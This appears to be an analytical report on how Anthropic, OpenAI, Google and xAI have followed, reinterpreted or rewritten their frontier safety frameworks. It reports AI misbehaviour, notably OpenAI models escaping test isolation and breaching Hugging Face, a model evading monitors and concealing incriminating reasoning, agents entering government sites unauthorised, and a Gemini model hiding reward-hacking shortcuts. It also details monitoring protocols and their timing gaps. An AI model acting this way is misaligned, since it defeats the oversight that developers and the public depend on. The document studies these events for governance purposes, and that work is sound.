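I think the case for giving labs discretion is much stronger for tests than for governance. A lab may need years of research to choose the right cyber threshold, but it can appoint an auditor or name who can stop a launch without any. Some companies have already written most of the governance rules that others lack, which supports this view.

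Another objection is that graders score what a company writes rather than what it does. A policy team could copy the best clauses from its competitors and raise the company's score towards 51 per cent without anyone running an extra test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A score can also understate what a company does. OpenAI's testers, for example, may work from detailed internal plans that would earn no credit from a grader who reads only the published framework.

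The Future of Life Institute partly avoids this problem by grading companies' tests separately from their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C-plus for testing, although their frameworks received different grades. This is only weak evidence that better framework text doesn't lead to better testing, because letter grades are coarse and the same experts awarded both sets. The framework grades also don't depend entirely on the text. The experts gave the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus each, largely because of the regulations they work under, although neither had published a framework.

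California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a lab has some reason to avoid precise promises, which are easier to break. But a lab could make precise commitments for each model and still be free to change its tests. Before seeing a model's results, it would give an independent auditor a dated document listing the tests, the scores that would trigger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. OpenAI already sets its indicative scores in advance, but its framework doesn't commit it to showing them to anyone outside the company.

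## What have AI labs done differently because of their safety frameworks?

Burdensome changes to a lab's work are evidence that it followed its safety framework, provided the framework named the condition for them in advance, staff acted when that condition arose, and they wouldn't have acted without the framework. The framework's wording alone can't show this. Anthropic and OpenAI have described several such changes in detail, but most of the evidence comes from these two labs, and they choose what to publish.

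### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds protections against persistent misuse and more capable thieves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, required ASL-3 for models that reached the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

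Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company came to use ASL-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to be released under ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 protections for its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined whether it crossed the threshold.

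Anthropic called this a precaution, but its policy required the protections by launch day. By Anthropic's own summary of the policy, the company had to apply the higher level whenever it had not yet established that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic did go beyond the policy by starting the work early.

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read both sides of a conversation and block a narrow range of harmful answers as Claude produces them. Staff listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower systems search conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic offers rewards to outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, methods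 that reliably get past the protections, and planned to respond to new ones within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

The security measures probably changed the routines of more employees. Someone who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Some code changes need extra reviews, although Claude helps with the routine ones. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out at the limited speed would take a thief a long time, giving security staff more chance to notice.

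These measures were among more than 100 new controls. The controls' scope excludes theft by state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. In its policy, Anthropic also expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2 per cent, a figure that includes "security-adjacent roles" and would be lower under a stricter definition.

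### Would Anthropic have built them anyway?

Anthropic would probably have adopted many of the security controls without the policy. It describes many of them as established practice at other security-conscious organisations, and it has commercial reasons to protect its model weights, which are its main asset. Anthropic discussed two-person approval in a July 2023 post, two months before it released the first version of its policy. The policy therefore can't have been the original source of that control, though it may have given Anthropic a deadline for putting it into practice.

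The policy's influence is easier to see in the classifiers. They cover the danger that the threshold describes, whereas a company worried mainly about its reputation might have started with fraud, harassment or embarrassing answers. Anthropic also announced the stronger protections only for Claude Opus 4, because it found that Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation, did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. If the company had wanted these filters on all its products anyway, it would have had little reason to tie them to the test results.

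The policy helps to explain why the work started after the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and why it focused on one type of weapon, although the people who wrote the policy may already have been worried about biological weapons and might have built something similar without it.

Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers' computing costs but not for staff time. It later reported that an early version raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduces their successor, reports that both problems made the system less practical to deploy. Anthropic had described the cost of the version it launched with Opus 4 only as "moderate". The successor adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. Engineers therefore kept working on the safeguard after the launch and made it cheap enough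 that a product team would have much less reason to want it removed.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the filters' weaknesses. Before the launch, outside testers and its own staff found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company said it had identified effective fixes. Researchers working on the successor later identified two classes of attack on the older filters. These findings don't show whether the filters have prevented an attack, since would-be attackers may be very rare and Anthropic would seldom learn what a blocked user had intended.

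### Testing before release

ASL-3 was a single large project, whereas the labs test for dangerous abilities with each major release. For Opus 4, the tests included tasks related to acquiring viruses and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic warned that tests take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold. It released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still investigating whether the model had crossed the threshold. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but it meant that the unfinished tests didn't delay the launch.

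OpenAI took longer to reach a decision about its model Astra. After several days of evaluations, the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day. It then took until 1 September to decide that Astra did meet the threshold. While working on the replacement benchmark of recent software flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI had to start disclosing to the software's maintainers. None of these announcements gives the number of testers or the hours they spent, so it is hard to compare the effort with the rest of the company's engineering.

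Testers also examined how Astra behaves when a task is very hard or impossible. In one simulation, OpenAI gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' work and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with Sol. Both tests were large and specific, but neither measures an ability that the cyber threshold covers.

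Outside testers have also changed what engineers do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, despite the tied letter grades, because of its broad set of tests and variety of outside testers. OpenAI's framework leaves independent testing largely to the company's discretion, so it does little to explain this work.

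Test results have changed some launches. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to expand access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some businesses and public agencies from finding and fixing their own security weaknesses. The limits followed from a threshold that OpenAI had published more than a year earlier.

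In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Safety staff evidently had enough influence to delay a product, but this explanation includes no capability threshold, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on a condition it had named in advance.

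It is also hard to say how long any of these launches was delayed. Axios noted in August that OpenAI had given no clear release date for Astra, so the public had no original schedule to compare with the actual one.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The most expensive changes at OpenAI followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes in general terms how, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, much as its framework tells testers to do. Frontier safety frameworks depend on tests of this kind.

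OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but nobody inside the company was monitoring the model involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. The company had mainly monitored models its staff were using and its most advanced training runs, not every test with tools.

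According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company then immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

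The new monitoring has several layers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity.

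If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is valuable because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. An engineer can stop a run without first persuading an executive that something is wrong, whereas a member of the Safety Advisory Group would have to persuade one before blocking a release. But the process is slow for software, because the alert and the investigation can each take half an hour, so a model could continue for about an hour. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often staff have received such an alert or paused anything.

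OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it. The figure covers only the monitored work and varies a lot between tasks, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is too broad. It is still a lot for a company short of computing power. The overhead of Anthropic's early classifiers was similar, so OpenAI's engineers may also find ways to reduce theirs.

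The monitoring may not catch everything. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found these weaknesses mostly by instructing the model to avoid detection, and in other tests Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. But engineers could run the monitoring as required and still miss a model that was hiding its actions, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

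### The incident or the threshold?

OpenAI has given two slightly different explanations of its pause. On 18 August it attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems. Astra had no part in the incident, so the incident and the evidence about Astra are separate reasons. The table sorts the changes by the reason OpenAI gave or implied.

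| Change in the work | Main reason | Had the framework named the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The incident | No |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | The incident, with the evidence about Astra in one account | Not for an incident |
| Monitoring training and tests that involve tools, for models as capable as Sol or more so | Mostly the incident | No |
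| Pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical ability | Yes |
| Monitoring all other use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical ability | Yes, but not this measure |
| Limiting access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Critical ability | Yes, but not this measure |

The incident seems to have started OpenAI's new monitoring programme, and the Critical threshold seems to have extended it. The programme covered training and tests with tools for models at Sol's level too. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical, so the Critical threshold can't explain that coverage. Only for Astra did OpenAI also require monitoring of all tool use, and it added this requirement after determining on 7 August that the model might be Critical.

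The timing also suggests that the incident was the first cause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference earlier in the week of the Astra announcement that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before the announcement, although some staff may already have seen the early results.

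The threshold still mattered, because without it OpenAI would have had no published reason to slow down after a high test score. Axios reported that the framework required the company to do so, and suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI reached the threshold just after a frightening demonstration of what weaker models could do. It might have been just as careful with Astra without a published framework, or much less careful without that incident. The threat of a Californian fine also gave the company a legal reason to act.

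OpenAI's strictest rule, to halt development of Critical models until it has adequate safeguards, has never been clearly tested. In August the company paused only the work on Astra that failed its new security requirements, and some training and testing continued. It had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the rule may not have applied. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

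### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont reported that the company had also just disclosed cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without authorisation. The August controls had not been enough, and OpenAI stopped because of another incident, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

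OpenAI proposed structured safety documentation during that pause. Developers would have to complete it before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For a training run, engineers might claim that the model can't reach the internet, and support this with a description of the network, the results of attempts to break out, and a plan for stopping the run if a barrier fails. A reviewer would then look for routes to the internet that the engineers had missed.

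Under a capability threshold, a team can continue as usual until tests suggest that its model is dangerous. With a safety case, the team has to explain why the run is safe before it continues, even if nobody has found a dangerous ability. A safety case might have helped before the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI underestimated its model. But the people who want to start the run usually know most about it, and they may write a persuasive document that nobody else can check. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

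By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its two staged reviews. Staff had already used a version of the first review for Astra. Before anyone could use Astra inside the company, where an unsafe model had already done damage, staff had to complete an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model respects its instructions and limits. OpenAI described this evaluation as "blocking".

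OpenAI also replaced some human judgement with automatic controls. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. On paper, this is a large improvement on August's half-hour for investigation.

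OpenAI changed its procedures after the incidents and was still writing a framework to codify the changes, so the framework can't have caused them. It could still be useful, because it might keep the controls in place once the memory of the incidents fades and the next deadline approaches.

### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to control them. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February and weakened this commitment. Anthropic still delayed training nine months later.

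Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay at the end of November. He explained that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed the extra weeks to improve both. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, and presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards the legislation Amodei proposes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, quotes the main passage.

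Anthropic's training delay is good evidence that a lab can make a costly change without a disaster forcing it to. It is much weaker evidence that safety frameworks cause such changes. Amodei didn't mention a threshold that the model had crossed, and by his account Anthropic set the standard shortly before acting on it. He also gave no test in that passage for deciding in January whether the company had met the standard. Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause, and its leaders could as easily have chosen not to delay training.

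The 2026 policy may have had some indirect influence. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals on which Anthropic publishes updates. By 2 April, staff had started two ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards. The goals are specific enough for outsiders to see whether Anthropic claims to have met them, and all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. But these are modest achievements, and the updates don't show that the projects or the report led to the training delay.

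People disagree about how much the delay will achieve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued the rest of its research and development.

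Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but they suggest that a small rule applied to every new model can matter more than a single conspicuous pause.

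Amodei estimated what Anthropic might lose to its competitors because of the six-week delay, and Lifland estimated how much later dangerous AI might arrive. Neither estimate covers how much Anthropic's engineers improve security and alignment during the delay, which was the company's stated reason for it. If the engineers make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

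## When have AI labs set aside or rewritten their own rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI have done expensive safety work that their frameworks called for. But labs have also released models without doing everything their own rules seemed to require. Most of the charges come from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the group's case against four labs and argues that labs tend to set aside commitments that conflict with a launch. Because the group collects violations, its work doesn't show how often labs keep their rules. But readers can check most of its charges against the labs' published documents, and some are much better supported than others.

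| Kind of departure | Lab and rule | What happened, or the charge | The lab's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed reading | OpenAI: protect against misaligned models once cyber ability is High | It released GPT-5.3-Codex without the full protections | The rule applies only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
| Disputed scope | Google: run new tests after a material increase in performance | It relied on tests of an older model when it upgraded Deep Think | The upgrade ran on the older model, and Google did extra tests |
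| Disputed scope | xAI: dishonesty below 50 per cent on a benchmark called MASK | It released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent | The score was no serious concern in a model meant for coding |
| Rewriting | Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | It dropped the commitment | Competitors would not pause, and the rule created pressure to find models safe |
| Accident | Google: don't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning | A training run did so | Google reported the mistake itself |

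### What OpenAI's cyber rule required

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cyber ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. Misalignment means the model itself works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards.

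OpenAI responded in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

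The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework, but not where OpenAI lists the safeguards. The rule is in a table with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The risk column explains that a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy might get past the company's technical controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. An engineer who used that column as a checklist would have concluded that the protection was required.

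The critics' reading is more natural, but OpenAI's has some support. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so a reader could match each safeguard to a risk, and the only risk that involves misalignment is the one that includes autonomy. But outsiders had not generally read it that way. The summary in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rewrite, described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment and didn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

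Even under OpenAI's interpretation, it was unclear whether the safeguards were required. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. When OpenAI ran the model in simulated computer networks, it completed 80 per cent of the attack scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But when Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

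OpenAI gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out High cyber ability. It could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to do harm. However, its tests were short and simple, and the model seldom deceived anyone unprompted.

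OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and so couldn't stop harm as it happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It doesn't claim to have met the rule as its critics understand it, so the dispute is about whether the rule applied at all.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this by amending the framework before the launch. Instead, it used the document announcing the High rating to explain what it had meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because California's law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

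### The argument after the Hugging Face breach

In July the condition that OpenAI had relied on in February became harder to dispute. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, the two models behind the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, operated on their own for days. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High for cyber ability, so Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. The rule covers only "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a security test doesn't qualify. That would be a fair reading, but it would mean that the framework didn't require these safeguards in the setting where the models did the damage.

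Several experts told Nolan that the models might even have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading of the definition. But he noted that OpenAI might have a defence, because the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models used may not have been serious enough. A model can also be rated Critical for a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, but that depends on what counts as new.

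OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if the breach didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. His complaint is reasonable, because outsiders knew a good deal about what these models had done and still couldn't tell whether the company's strictest rule applied.

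### Google's upgrade to Deep Think

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind had published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, in November 2025.

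The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) gives her inference some support, describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the article is a journalist's summary of a product launch, so it is only moderate evidence about which model was running.

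Google's rule applies to a material increase in performance, whatever the cause. A score that more than doubles is a material increase by most standards, even though ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure any dangerous ability. Part of the increase may have come from the mode and not from a new model, because a model can often solve more problems if it has longer to work on them, but that doesn't help Google much under this rule.

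Whether Google tested the upgraded version matters more, and the company says it did. If so, it may have kept its rule and failed only to publish the results. Gallagher's evidence suggests that Google's first answer was incomplete at best, but it doesn't establish that Google launched an untested model.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The charge against xAI is the easiest to check because the rule set a numerical limit. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK benchmark compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief about the answer and contradicts it under pressure.

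Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), a report on a new coding model. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9 per cent. xAI said this did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had designed the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the dishonesty might come partly from its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request that didn't clearly involve a prohibited activity.

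Gallagher says that xAI considered the threshold inapplicable to a coding model, which goes a little beyond xAI's text, since that text doesn't mention the threshold. The framework contained no exception for coding models, so judging by the published documents, xAI broke its rule. Elsewhere in the same report, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on its main model, Grok 4.

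AI Lab Watch, a project run by Zach Stein-Perlman, noticed the breach before The Midas Project did. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) credits the project, and Stein-Perlman accused xAI of breaking its safety policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI published the score, however, so anyone who compared the two documents could see the breach, whereas a less open company might have left the test out.

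The limit may have provided little safety in the first place. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published shortly after the framework came out, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A limit of 50 per cent is also very generous, since a model could lie on almost half of the questions and still pass. Keeping the rule might have delayed a launch without making anyone much safer, an example of means–ends decoupling.

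The limit may have influenced a later xAI model. According to Gallagher, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. Engineers may have worked on the model until it passed, or the result may be a coincidence. If they did work towards the limit, they could have made the model more honest in general or only better at this benchmark, and a single score can't show which.

xAI kept the MASK limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a December version that it wrote to comply with California's new law. Six months later it removed the limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes "a set of benchmarks" for the risk of losing control of a model, but doesn't name MASK or give a passing score. The company now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". Dropping a poor measure may have been sensible.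 But xAI put no other number in its place, and an outsider could not now repeat the comparison that exposed the coding model.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause. Gallagher considers this her most important case, although she doesn't identify any model that the old policy would have stopped.

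Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has defended the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Suppose that tests leave it unclear whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards for such a model aren't ready. If staff conclude that it could, the company must stop while its competitors continue; otherwise, it can carry on. The staff work for the company that would lose money by stopping, so they have a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

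A strict rule could make a lab's safety reports less honest, because a lab that has to stop when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to report it. In the disputed case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI did not have to provide further safeguards because it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy. There is no evidence that commercial pressure influenced that conclusion, but an outsider can't rule it out.

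However, dropping the rule doesn't remove the pressure. Anthropic's leaders still have to decide whether to slow down, which would still set the company back as much, and they now have no advance promise to help them resist that pressure. Anthropic could also have kept the rule and let an independent body judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Employees would then have had much less opportunity to interpret the results in the company's favour, but the company would have had to accept an outsider's power to stop its work.

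Anthropic's earlier policy partly addressed this problem with a rule that led the company to add protections to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. Under such a rule, doubtful results lead to more caution instead of less. But Anthropic could add those protections and still launch on time. A pause of unknown length would be a far greater burden, and Karnofsky's argument is most convincing when the consequence is that severe.

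Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave *TIME* a different reason, saying that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, a pause by one lab would achieve little, because others would build equally dangerous models soon afterwards. The incentives are similar to those that Foorthuis and colleagues described for architecture rules, where one project bears the burden of compliance and the whole organisation benefits.

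Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this outcome in July 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a lab whose safety commitments reduced its profits. Gallagher agrees with much of Kaplan's argument. She thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but she concludes that every lab needs binding standards. She also objects that Anthropic had meanwhile written a thinner document for regulators.

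The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's reviewers said in the same assessment that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent advocates who share its concerns.

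For OpenAI, "weakened" is the most that the text supports, since the 2025 framework still requires a halt at the Critical threshold.

A company that openly rewrites a rule hasn't broken it, and organisations are better off being able to correct bad rules. But the rewrite makes the company's remaining rules less credible, because staff and outsiders learn that a commitment may last only until it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run shows that its leaders were still willing to make sacrifices, but a promise to pause was supposed to bind them even when they were unwilling.

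### A mistake in Google's training

Labs can also break a rule without anyone deciding to. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating or deception. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to keep those signs out of its reasoning while behaving just as badly. Google therefore avoids such penalties.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that went wrong. It had meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, or getting a reward without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning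 might have thought the model had improved.

Google's training system allowed a penalty that the company's own norm prohibited. The norm was sound, and the experience gave Google further evidence for it. The people involved had no evident reason to break it, and no one disputed what it meant. An automatic check on where penalties apply might have stopped the training run before it started, but publishing the norm more prominently would not have helped.

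The mistake also matters for safeguards such as OpenAI's new monitoring, which relies partly on models' written reasoning.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

A lab also needs enough people with enough time to carry out its framework. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), summarising the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

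OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, published the denial above the article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

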